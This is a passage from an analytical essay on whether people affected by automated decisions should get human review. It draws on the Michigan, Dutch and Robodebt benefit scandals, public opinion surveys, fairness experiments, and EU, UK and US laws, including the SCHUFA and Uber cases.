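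The courts were slower to act. Jennifer Lord, a lawyer for the accused, had filed a class action in 2015, and InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system* quotes her fear that some people would never have a remedy. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the deadline for suing ran from the day the state took a person's money rather than the day it sent the notice. In 2022 it ruled that people could claim damages from the state for taking their property without due process. The state then settled for $20 million. It also agreed to replace MiDAS, and Bridge Michigan reports a $78 million contract with Deloitte for the replacement.

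### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax office pays childcare benefit to parents in advance, and parents must pay part of the cost of childcare themselves. From 2013 the office used software to score applications for the risk of error or fraud and sent those with the highest scores to officials for checking. The score depended partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The officials did not learn why a particular family had scored highly. Other families came under suspicion without any score, because investigators had targeted the childcare agency they used.

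The next step ruined people. Dutch News (2023) reports that officials treated minor errors, such as sending a document late, as fraud. Parents then had to repay everything they had received. Suppose a mother received €12,000 in a year and was due to pay €1,200 herself, but could prove she had paid only €1,000 of that. The tax office would demand the full €12,000 back, when the sensible response would be to deal with the missing €200.

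Tens of thousands of parents faced wrongful accusations and demands between 2004 and 2019. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) describes broken marriages and lost homes, and says that social workers removed more than 1,600 children from affected families.

Humans were involved at every stage. Officials read the files, demanded the documents and signed the decisions. Parents who appealed reached judges with full authority to overturn those decisions, but the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years before reversing its position in October 2019. Until then, a careful reviewer could get every fact in the mother's file right and still find that she owed €12,000, because the rule the reviewer was applying was itself wrong.

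A Dutch parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that ministers, civil servants, parliament and judges had played a part in the wrong done to parents accused of childcare fraud, according to Dutch News' *'Unparalleled wrong' was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020). Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned the next month, but his party won the election two months later and he led the next government. The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax office €2.75 million in 2021, partly for using nationality in the risk score.

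Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) reports that a second inquiry, set up to find out how the affair could have happened, blamed MPs, the legal system, government agencies and the media for a climate of suspicion. That may well be historically accurate, but it is unsatisfying as accountability because blaming a general climate gives a parent no one in particular to demand an explanation from.

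The government promised each recognised victim at least €30,000, but an investigation by the newspaper NRC found that about 20,000 parents had received compensation without being entitled to it (NL Times, 2026). At €30,000 each, that would come to €600 million. The ministry did not explicitly deny the finding, but said it could not give a reliable number without reassessing every file. It had assumed that its records of letters to parents were incomplete, so it believed parents who said they had not received one.

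The rule that paid parents €30,000 was defensible in 2021. The people waiting had already lost years to officials who demanded proof of everything, and paying some of them wrongly did less harm than refusing the others again. But the rule was also applied to thousands of cases without a close look at each. Parents had no reason to appeal against receiving the money, so the errors came to light through a newspaper.

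### The people, the rules and the software

These cases give considerable support to the view that machines are not the special problem. In 2015 Australian officials tested a manual version of Robodebt, in which staff used the same tax data to raise a debt if a claimant did not reply. Averaging a year's income in this way was just as unlawful when a clerk did it as when a computer did. The Dutch tax office did not need software to demand €12,000 over €200, and the worst conduct in the three affairs was by officials who misled colleagues and an ombudsman. A law requiring a person to sign each Robodebt letter would not have brought the 2014 legal advice to light.

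Robodebt could not have reached its scale without automation. The plan was to review 866,857 mismatches from three financial years, which would have taken 43 years at the old rate of 20,000 files a year. From September 2016 the department was sending out 20,000 letters a week. It managed this by dropping the telephone calls and the inquiries to employers, which would have revealed, for example, that a claimant had only worked until Christmas. The Royal Commission's overview, in barnoldlaw's copy, calls the removal of staff critical to the savings the government expected. The people who proposed Robodebt were choosing whether to check at all, rather than choosing between accurate software and error-prone officials, and the software made it possible to skip the checks for hundreds of thousands of people.

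The Dutch affair shows that a bureaucracy can do great damage even with people in charge of the decisions, but it took 15 years to affect tens of thousands of families. Robodebt affected 433,000 people in little more than four years. Both kinds of system can produce correlated errors, but software spreads them faster and removes the staff who might have objected.

These cases give little support to either side of the debate over a right of review, since all three governments already had one. Michigan's appeals worked for the few people who used them but failed everyone who never got the letter. Australia's tribunal also worked, but no one was responsible for applying its reasoning in one claimant's case to the next 1,000. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* treats that failure as one of the reasons Robodebt lasted so long. The Dutch appeals failed because the judges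 agreed with the tax office, and it is hard to see how a right to a second human opinion could have helped until the judges or the tax office changed the rule.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called for a clear path to review and a body to audit automated decisions. The Ombudsman's clean report on the scheme in 2017 is a reason to want a path to review even where an audit body exists.

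Governments set up inquiries into systems that failed, not systems that worked, so three disasters can't show how often automated benefit systems go wrong, or whether they do so more often than clerks. This selection probably makes software look worse than it is. When one rule harms 433,000 people in the same way, they can find each other, hire a lawyer and get into the newspapers. If clerks had made the same number of unconnected mistakes, each victim would have had a private grievance and no inquiry would have followed.

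Hindsight also distorts judgments of blame. An investigator who reads thousands of documents about a failed programme will nearly always find a memo that predicted the failure. To judge how much blame people deserve for ignoring it, the investigator would want to know how many similar memos were written about programmes that did no harm. This matters less for Robodebt, because the warning was about what the law required, and anyone could have checked it by reading the Act.

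This problem affects Michigan's figures less than the rest, because they compare software alone with software and investigators in the same agency over the same two years. Australia could make a similar comparison. Before Robodebt, its officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year using telephone calls and employers' records, and presumably got some of them wrong. Rechecking a random sample of those old debts would show how accurate the officers were before the software replaced them.

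## What people affected by decisions want from review

In March 2026, Australia's privacy regulator, the OAIC, asked a nationally representative sample of 1,504 adults which conditions they considered essential before an organisation used AI to make a decision that might affect them. *Digital technologies* (OAIC, 2026) reports that 81% chose a right to have a human review decisions, up from 73% in 2023.

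Respondents could choose as many conditions as they liked, and they wanted nearly everything on the list. For example, 80% chose limits on how long outside AI suppliers keep personal information, and 79% wanted organisations to tell them when AI was in use. Respondents didn't have to give anything up to choose a condition, so the 81% figure shows that human review is popular but not what people would sacrifice for it. The share who wanted organisations to validate the AI's accuracy rose by 14 points, compared with 8 for human review, which looks more like growing caution about AI in general than new enthusiasm for human review.

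Only 25% of respondents found it acceptable to use AI for decisions such as loan approvals or benefit eligibility, whereas 64% accepted it for detecting fraud. Yet Robodebt and MiDAS were both meant to catch people who had been overpaid benefits. Perhaps respondents were thinking of other kinds of fraud detection, such as a bank blocking a stolen card.

### British and American surveys

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), written with the Alan Turing Institute, reports a survey of 3,513 UK residents from October and November 2024. Asked what would make them more comfortable with AI, 65% chose procedures for appealing its decisions, 72% chose laws and regulation, and 61% chose information on how a system had reached a decision about them. NatCen, which ran the survey, describes the appeals option as an appeal to a human in *How does the public feel about Artificial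 Intelligence (AI)?*. NatCen recruits its panel at random, so the sample is good, but only 18% of respondents had heard of AI being used to assess eligibility for benefits, so most were giving a first reaction.

The British researchers also asked people to weigh accuracy against explanation, after telling them that AI systems often aim to be faster and more accurate than people but cannot always explain their decisions. Only 8% of respondents thought accuracy mattered more. Some 62% wanted an explanation every time, including 37% who thought that humans should always make the decision and be able to explain it. About a quarter therefore insisted on an explanation but not on a human, so a reviewer who confirmed a refusal but could not explain it would not give them what they wanted.

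Americans seem to want a right to a human decision, not only to human review. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports on 5,154 adults surveyed in July 2026. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final call without supervision on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure, and between 45% and 54% would keep it out of those decisions altogether. The online panel wasn't a random sample, so the percentages are less reliable than the British ones, but a majority this large is unlikely to be an accident of sampling.

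### What job seekers said

In March 2026 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), cited the views of "the people we surveyed" in *Recruitment rewired*. These were 33 job seekers in four online focus groups, so the evidence is more limited than that phrase suggests. Revealing Reality's *Understanding public perceptions towards automated decision-making in recruitment* (2025) summarises their discussions. The researchers chose one group for its negative attitudes to automation, and many participants had recently had a string of rejections. Their answers can't support national percentages, but two-hour discussions can bring out reasons that a tick-box survey cannot.

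All the participants disliked the idea of fully automated hiring, and almost all wanted a human to make the final decision, with spot checks along the way. Most were happy for software to filter out applications that missed a basic requirement. They generally assumed that people decide better, because people have common sense and can read between the lines, but they gave few other reasons when asked. Some thought software might be fairer than a manager who dislikes older applicants. One participant saw no point in having a person check the software's results when the person "could have just looked in the first place".

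Most of the job seekers did not believe that fully automated hiring happened. The ICO then spoke to more than 30 employers and concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions at some stage. An applicant who assumes that a recruiter read her CV has no reason to ask for human review, so the right could go unused because people don't know it applies to them.

### When people choose for themselves

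Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans to suppose that an AI tool had been proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Even then, 81% wanted to rely on both, 14% on a human alone and 3% on the AI alone. Only the 14% clearly preferred the less accurate option. The 81% were not necessarily indifferent to accuracy, because respondents were not told that the AI was better than the two together, and most people probably expect two readers to beat one. Vaccaro and colleagues found that this natural expectation is wrong on average when the AI is the better of the two.

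In an experiment by Sele and Chugunova (2022), reported in *Putting a Human in the Loop*, 66% of participants preferred an algorithm's recommendations to equally accurate human ones when they had to hand over the decision completely. The share rose by 7 percentage points when they could adjust the recommendations, but their adjustments made the final decisions worse.

*Worse Than Human?* (2022) similarly found that consumers preferred to have an algorithm decide about them in a range of scenarios. According to Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers*, the most important factors were price, accuracy, stakes, speed and whether a human or an algorithm was the default. If people tend to stay with whichever decider they are given, some of the demand for humans in the surveys may come from humans having always been the default.

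Choosing a decider in advance is different from seeking a reviewer after a refusal. A person who thinks she deserves to win wants whichever process is more likely to get the decision right, but by the time she seeks review, she knows that the software's decision went against her.

Henrietta Lyons and colleagues studied that second situation in *What's the Appeal?* (2022). They asked people to choose between review processes that differed in who did the reviewing, whether the person affected could take part, and how long it took, then used the many choices to work out how much each feature mattered. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick answer.

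In *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) then tested a theory of why people prefer human review. They proposed that people want control over the review to improve their chances of a favourable result, and that a human seems easier to influence than software. In their online study, people with a greater desire for control over their lives preferred human review more strongly. Participants valued interacting with the reviewer because it let them influence her and make sure she understood.

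A claimant may influence a reviewer by showing her a payslip that the software never saw, or by being likeable. New evidence raises the reviewer's catch rate, while likeability raises her false override rate, and a preference for a reviewer who can be influenced could include both. It would help to know how many people would still choose a human who was less likely to reverse the decision. Suppose a refused claimant could choose between a person who reverses 20% of refusals and software that reverses 25%. On Lyons and colleagues' theory, many would switch to the software once they saw these figures. Those who still chose the person would want something other than a better chance of winning.

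### The result, the hearing and the explanation

How fair people think a decision is depends heavily on whether it went their way. In a randomised survey of workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) found that getting a favourable result affected participants' fairness ratings more than being told the algorithm was strongly biased against particular groups. People will therefore tend to call a sound process unfair when the decision goes against them, and may overlook a bad process when it favours them.

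A right of appeal seems to matter separately from the result. Martin and Waldman (2022), in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, showed people short invented cases in which a firm's algorithm made a decision, and varied the result, the safeguards and the data the algorithm used. Notices and impact statements did little to make participants see the decision as more legitimate, but offering an appeal helped when the result was bad. Neither an appeal nor a good result could make up for a decision based on something arbitrary or objectionable, such as the day of the week or race. By that standard, a better appeals process would not have made the Dutch tax office's risk score legitimate, because the score used nationality.

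Other researchers showed 267 people loan decisions and independently varied whether there was an explanation, human oversight and a way to contest the result. Explanations made people feel better informed, and the chance to contest made the procedure seem fairer, but human oversight had no detectable effect. The participants were only imagining the loan, and a sample of 267 could miss a small effect. Even so, some people who tell pollsters they want a human may mostly want a way to object. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, add that it matters who the human is, because people judge fairness partly by how capable and honest they think the decision-maker is.

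Reuben Binns and colleagues tested explanations in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018). They gave participants invented decisions on matters such as loans and insurance, with explanations in different styles. One style listed how much each fact had counted, and another described a similar past case. The style affected how just a decision seemed mainly when participants could compare several styles. A refused borrower normally gets only one letter, so rewording it probably wouldn't do much for a bank's reputation.

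Binns and colleagues' participants also objected to arbitrary rules, to being judged on other people's behaviour, and to the indignity of being treated this way. A reviewer could relieve the indignity by listening to the borrower. But if she then used the same score to decide whether the borrower would repay, she could do little about the objection to being judged on other people's behaviour.

### Losing trust and assigning blame

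In their 2015 experiments, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people lost confidence in a statistical model faster than in a human who made the same mistake. They called this *algorithm aversion*. Participants chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or on a person's, and in one task the forecasts were about how well business students had done. Participants who had seen the model's forecasts, including its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even though it was more accurate than the person and even when they had seen that themselves.

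Yochanan Bigman and colleagues found what looks like the opposite in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (2023). Across eight studies, people read about a company whose hiring discriminated against women. They were less outraged when an algorithm was responsible than when a person was, and less willing to hold the company legally liable. This was because they did not think an algorithm had a prejudiced motive.

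The two findings are compatible because people's confidence in a decider depends on whether they think it is competent, while their outrage depends on whether they think it meant harm. Algorithm aversion gives a company a reason to hide its software's errors, since customers may leave over a mistake they would have forgiven in a clerk. Weaker outrage makes it easier for the company to admit to discrimination if it can blame the software. A benefit claimant who has lost faith in the software still has to deal with it, while the public is less angry with the office that bought it.

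Participants were right that software has no ill will toward women, but someone at the company decided whether to check its results for bias. An inquiry can find out who made that kind of decision, as the Robodebt inquiry did. Most victims of a biased hiring tool will never get an inquiry, which is a good reason not to let liability depend on how angry people are.

### From a preference to a right

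The demand for human decisions has not faded so far, though Coglianese, in The Regulatory Review, expects it to as people get used to good automated ones. Rutgers reports that the share of Americans who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% in late 2024 to 72% in the summer of 2026, while overall confidence in AI to act in the public interest stayed at 46%. Daily users were about as worried as everyone else. The Ada Lovelace Institute reports that the share of people in Britain concerned about AI in welfare assessments rose from 44% to 59% in two years.

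This isn't a fair test of his prediction, because using a chatbot is very different from receiving a correct benefit decision in a day instead of a year. Dietvorst's experiments give some reason to doubt the prediction, since in them experience of the model put people off. But attitudes can also change for reasons unrelated to how well the systems work, and if the right to review depended on attitudes, the people who held it would have to change too. Between late 2024 and August 2026, confidence fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans.

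Preferences deserve more attention when they concern legitimacy, meaning people's willingness to accept a decision that goes against them. A benefits office needs that acceptance from claimants who lose, and Martin and Waldman's result suggests that an appeal helps to secure it. In the British survey, discomfort with AI decisions was somewhat higher among people on low incomes (68%) and people with few digital skills (69%) than in the population as a whole (63%). These results also lend some support to the philosophical case for letting people take part, because they show that the interest in doing so is widespread. Huq could accept this and still deny that the interest amounts to a right.

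The demand for human review does not show that reviewers get cases right. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), which analysed submissions on Australia's proposed AI ethics framework, found many calls for human review but few that considered whether existing methods of review would suit algorithmic decisions. Those methods exist to catch human errors and biases, so a tribunal member who is good at recognising an official's prejudice may not know how to find a fault in a database.

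People may also be satisfied with very little influence over a decision. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that participants were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, and that it hardly mattered how small the adjustments were. A benefits office could exploit this by giving every refused claimant a prompt, courteous interview with a reviewer who never changes a decision. Claimants might well rate the process as fair, even though it would correct no wrongful refusals.

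## Laws on human review and their enforcement

The main laws on automated decisions generally expect a reviewer who has the power to change the result. They agree much less about which decisions people can have reviewed. An organisation can sometimes avoid the duty to offer review just by having an employee give the final approval, so much of the legal argument is about whether software really made the decision.

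### The European right and its exceptions

Since May 2018, Article 22 of the GDPR has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 therefore contains both rights that this debate tends to confuse. The woman who wants £5,000 has a right to a human decision unless an exception applies. If the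 bank relies on a contract or her consent, she has a right of human review instead.

Article 22 requires a law that authorises automated decisions to contain "suitable measures" to protect people, but doesn't list human review among them. A public body such as a benefits office will normally rely on such a law, because it usually has no contract with a claimant, and a claimant who needs the money can hardly give free consent. Article 22 thus guarantees a human reviewer more firmly against a bank than against the state, although most of the philosophical case for such a right concerns the state. Ordinary appeals to tribunals, which are available whether a clerk or a computer made the decision, fill much of this gap.

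Article 22 sets no deadline of its own for the review. Under the GDPR's general rules, an organisation has one month to tell someone what it has done about a request, or up to three if the matter is complex. It can charge a fee only if the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. Neither Article 22 nor the general rules require the reviewer to be independent, so a bank can assign the review to a colleague of the person who chose the software.

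A person also needs to know what to contest. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. The Court suggested that it might help to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Such an explanation could make review more accurate, since a customer who learns that she was refused because of an unpaid bill can check whether the bill was hers.

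### From a ban to a permission

The UK used to have the same Article 22, but since 5 February 2026 it has allowed most automated decisions, provided that the organisation tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two systems, notes that a British organisation can now base automated decisions on its own legitimate interests, which the EU does not allow.

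Britain has in effect given up most of the right to a human decision but kept a right of human review. A borrower who is refused a loan may notice little difference, because banks could often rely on the contract exception before the change. The change probably matters more where no contract is involved, for example when a company flags someone in a shared fraud database. Ministers can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement, so they can change the scope of the right without a new Act.

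The European Commission proposed a similar change in November 2025, in its Digital Omnibus package. The proposal would replace the right not to be subject to an automated decision with a statement that organisations may make such decisions if a listed condition applies. It would also let them use the contract exception "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means".

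The clause about contracts matters more than the new opening. A bank can nearly always hire a loan officer, so on a strict reading it can almost never show that automation is necessary. The Commission's clause would remove that difficulty. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who works for the digital rights network EDRi, objects in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* that automation could then become lawful simply because a company has built its business around it. Her reading seems right, though the bank would still have to give the borrower a human reviewer. The borrower would lose most of her claim to have a person make the initial decision.

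The member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, have been less keen to rewrite the opening of Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early Council text because it appeared to drop the change to the article's structure. A later draft, dated 21 May and published in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), restores the words "shall have the right not to be subject to". Yet its recital still provides that an organisation may automate a decision even if a person could have made it, and that an organisation with several equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive. The draft also keeps human intervention for decisions based on a contract or consent.

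That compromise would still look like a ban but would widen the exception that banks, insurers and employers are most likely to use. The member states revised the package again in June, according to the Council of the EU's *Presidency Note* (2026), and agreed their negotiating position on 21 October. The May draft is therefore a guide to that position, not its final wording. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* summarises the October position without mentioning Article 22. The press has mainly covered the use of personal data to train AI, as in Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026).

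The European Parliament had not adopted a position when the Council announced its own, and negotiations cannot begin until Parliament does. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports that most members of the centre-right European People's Party have leaned towards looser digital rules and that centre-left members want to keep the current ones. Until the two institutions agree, the 2018 text of Article 22 applies.

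### California and Colorado

California's privacy agency has written rules for businesses that use software to replace or substantially replace human decisions in areas such as lending, housing, education, employment and health care. The main duties are due to apply from 1 January 2027. The rules cover companies above certain sizes but not public agencies, so Californians will have rights under them against a large lender but not a benefits office.

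The basic right is to opt out before the software decides. A business need not offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. Companies will usually find appeals cheaper, because only some of the people they refuse will appeal, while anyone may opt out. A company can therefore choose to replace the right to opt out with a right to human review.

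Another exception bears on the dispute about accuracy. An employer can also refuse the opt-out if it uses a tool solely to assess whether applicants can do the job, and the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. A similar exception covers software that allocates work or sets pay. California thus allows a right to be withheld because of how well the software performs, which Wallace and Castro would presumably welcome. However, the exception sets no maximum error rate and does not require a comparison with how well a recruiter would have done.

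A separate California bill, SB 947, concerns discipline and dismissal. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 7, in October 2025. It would have stopped employers from relying only on software to discipline or dismiss workers. An employer that relied mainly on software would have needed a human reviewer to gather other information, such as a supervisor's evaluation or the worker's personnel file. This requirement was sensible because it would have given the reviewer something to check the software's data against.

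Colorado's SB 26-189 provides for human review of adverse decisions "to the extent commercially reasonable". The state's 2024 AI Act had provided for an appeal with human review "if technically feasible". A company can nearly always have someone read a file, so the older limit would rarely have excused it from review. The newer wording lets a company argue that review costs too much.

Citron's objection to weighing costs one case at a time applies here. A $50 review looks unreasonable for a loan that would have earned the lender $20, even if the review could expose a false record behind 1,000 refusals. In Colorado, the company that weighs the cost also pays for the review. The protection the phrase offers will depend on who can challenge the company's judgement. A court order has limited enforcement in Colorado, so this may not be settled soon.

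### Decisions that software only influences

Laws that cover only fully automated decisions do not protect people turned down by an official who followed a machine's recommendation. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged his prison sentence because the judge had seen his COMPAS scores, which rated him a high risk. The company that made COMPAS treated its method as a trade secret. Loomis argued that he could not test the scores' accuracy and that they described groups rather than him.

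The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It noted that Loomis could check the answers and public records used to produce the scores, though not how the software had weighed them. The court held that a judge may consider COMPAS scores if they do not determine the sentence, and must give other reasons that independently support it. The report a judge receives must also warn, among other things, that studies have raised questions about how COMPAS treats minority offenders.

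The ruling assumes that judges can tell how much a risk score affected their decisions. The judge in Loomis's case said he would have passed the same sentence without the scores. He may have been right, but nobody could check, and the experiments with risk scores give reason to doubt that people know how much a prediction has influenced them. A human made the decision throughout, but Loomis had no way to contest the software's contribution to it.

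The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many used for credit scoring, recruitment and public benefits. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them while they are in use. The overseers must be able to interpret the output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. For most remote biometric identification, such as matching a face against a watchlist, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

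Article 86 gives a person the right to a clear explanation of the system's role in an adverse decision and of the decision's main elements, even if a human made the decision. Such a right might have helped Loomis. But it does not oblige anyone to reconsider the case, and a refused applicant can't use Article 14 to get a review, because that article only imposes a duty to make oversight possible.

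The EU has also delayed these protections. The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect in August 2026, but Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI* reported in the spring that the Council and Parliament both wanted to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Council gave final approval to the amending law on 29 June 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, so the delay probably postpones its practical effect too.

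Two narrower EU laws go further. The revised Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, gives borrowers a right to an explanation and a human review whenever the assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing, so a lender can't avoid this duty by having a clerk approve each refusal. The Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, requires a human to decide whether to suspend or close a platform worker's account. The worker can then ask for a review and must get a written reply within two weeks. The directive also protects staff from dismissal for overseeing automated systems, which matters if their employer wants them to agree with the software.

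| Law | Decisions covered | When a person comes in | Reviewer's powers | Main limits | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated, with significant effects | Before, or afterwards on request if an exception applies | Authority to change the decision, under regulators' guidance | Contract, law, explicit consent | Fines, compensation |
| UK rules since February 2026 | Solely automated, with significant effects | Afterwards, on request | Authority to change the decision, under regulator's guidance | Stricter rules for sensitive data | Fines, compensation |
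| California privacy rules | Software replaces or substantially replaces a person | Before, by opt-out, or afterwards, by appeal | Authority to overturn | Human appeal replaces opt-out; some hiring and work tools | State penalties |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Adverse decisions | Afterwards | Human review | "Commercially reasonable" | Court order limits enforcement |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 86 | High-risk systems, even if a person decides | During use | Overseer can disregard the output or stop the system | No right to a review; postponed | Mainly fines |
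| Consumer Credit Directive | Credit checks involving automated processing | Afterwards, on request | Review of the assessment and the decision | Consumer credit only | Set by national law |
| Platform Work Directive | Restricting, suspending or closing a worker's account | Before, with a review afterwards | Authority to override | Platform work only | Correction or compensation |

Other laws provide for a review but don't require a person to carry it out. Brazil's data protection law lets people request a review of an automated decision, but changes in 2019 removed the requirement for a human reviewer. In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires companies that sell credit and background reports to investigate entries that people dispute, usually within 30 days and free of charge. This duty applies whether a clerk or a program made the mistake. It is close to the technology-neutral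 right that ITIF asked for, and it suits cases of false records like Catherine Taylor's.

### What counts as meaningful involvement

Laws that cover only automated decisions need a way to tell a person who makes a decision from one who only approves the system's output. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) follows the usual approach and defines an automated decision as one made without *meaningful* human involvement. Under 2018 guidance from European regulators, a token gesture does not count as involvement. The guidance requires that the person have the authority and competence to change the decision and consider all the relevant data.

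California has turned this into a three-part test. The person must know how to interpret the software's output and use it in the decision, must analyse the output together with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. The clerk who approves each refusal in five seconds might pass the first and third parts, but she would fail the second unless the file was short enough to analyse in that time.

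In an earlier case, decided in 2023, an Amsterdam appeal court applied the European standard to Uber. Drivers had sued after the company closed their accounts over alleged fraud. Uber said that a team of its employees had made the decisions. The court found that the employees' involvement was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what they knew or what qualified them to judge the evidence.

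None of these tests measures whether the person improves the decision. A well-trained loan officer who studied every file and had full authority to depart from the score would be meaningfully involved in the legal sense, even if she made the software's results worse. A reviewer who agrees with an excellent system 99% of the time may be doing her job properly, yet look to a regulator as if she simply approves whatever it produces. Overrides alone are a poor guide to whether a reviewer improves decisions, as the European Commission's experiment with recruiters and bankers also suggested.

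The next large test is likely to come from recruitment. Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment* reports that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, has chosen automated hiring for its coordinated enforcement in 2027. It also questions whether a recruiter really decides anything if she can reject applicants with a single click and seldom has cause to question the software. A regulator could partly answer this from the employer's logs, which may show how long recruiters had each application open and whether they looked at anything besides the score.

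### SCHUFA and the credit score

SCHUFA is Germany's main credit bureau. It collects records of people's debts and sells lenders scores that estimate how likely people are to pay. After receiving unfavourable information from SCHUFA, a lender refused credit to a person whom the court papers call OQ. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated the score, and asked it to delete entries that OQ said were wrong. SCHUFA supplied the score and a general description of its method but kept the weight of each factor secret. It said that it only informed lenders, who made the decisions themselves.

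The privacy regulator in the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, so OQ went to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the Court of Justice. While the case was pending, Wery (2023) explained the difficulty in *Le credit scoring est-il un profilage et/ou une décision automatisée ?*. Profiling, which uses data to evaluate or predict something about a person, is close to a fully automated decision but not the same. SCHUFA profiled people and the lender refused them, so each could say that it had not done both.

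In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the Wiesbaden court, a low score led lenders to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case. The Court of Justice was worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, OQ would have to ask for an explanation from a lender that did not know how SCHUFA had reached the score, while SCHUFA, which did know, would not have to give one under the rules on automated decisions.

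Lord Kamall faced a similar arrangement at the airport, where staff could not explain a flag raised elsewhere. The ruling moves the duty to the organisation that knows the reason. The lender still has a part in the remedy, because SCHUFA can correct an entry and recalculate the score, but only the lender can grant the loan. A borrower may therefore need a review from both.

"Draws strongly" is a vague threshold. If one lender refuses 98 out of 100 low scorers and another refuses 55 after reading their bank statements, SCHUFA has probably made an automated decision about the first lender's applicants and perhaps not about the second's. Yet SCHUFA ran the same calculation for all of them, and it may not know how each lender uses the score. The ruling brought credit scores within Article 22 but did not ban them. The Court left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law validly authorised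 the scoring, though it expressed serious doubts about the relevant provision.

### Uber's suspended drivers

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined Uber €824,990,000. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, which the human rights group Ligue des droits de l'Homme passed to the French regulator. The Dutch authority took over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

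The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber for automated decisions made between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The authority found that Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it flagged suspected fraud or when customers' ratings were too low, and permanently deactivated them if low ratings persisted. Drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were deactivated. The authority concluded that these decisions were fully automated, which the GDPR prohibited, and that Uber had not told drivers enough about them. It also found that Uber had since stopped the violations.

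Uber denies that it automated permanent deactivations and has appealed the fine. It told Reuters, less categorically, that it "no longer" deactivated accounts permanently through automated systems alone (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*). Uber also said that its current policies include human review and let drivers contest suspensions, but those policies don't show how it treated drivers before 2023. No court has yet given a final judgment.

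Even if Uber wins the argument about permanent deactivations, the temporary ones are still at issue. A driver who lives on fares can't wait long for an answer. Suppose software suspends him on Monday for taking a needlessly long route, and a reviewer learns on Friday that the road was closed. The reviewer corrects the error, but the driver has already lost most of a week's work. For decisions like this, the timing of the review may matter as much as the reviewer's skill, which is presumably why the Platform Work Directive requires a human decision before a suspension.

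Drivers suspended for suspected route fraud also need a different kind of review from drivers removed for low ratings. A reviewer can check a suspicious route against a map and a list of roadworks. A low rating records what passengers thought, and a reviewer would struggle to prove them wrong unless she could see, for example, that several ratings came from people complaining about the fare. If a company gave both groups the same quick look at the file, it would probably help the drivers accused of fraud much more.

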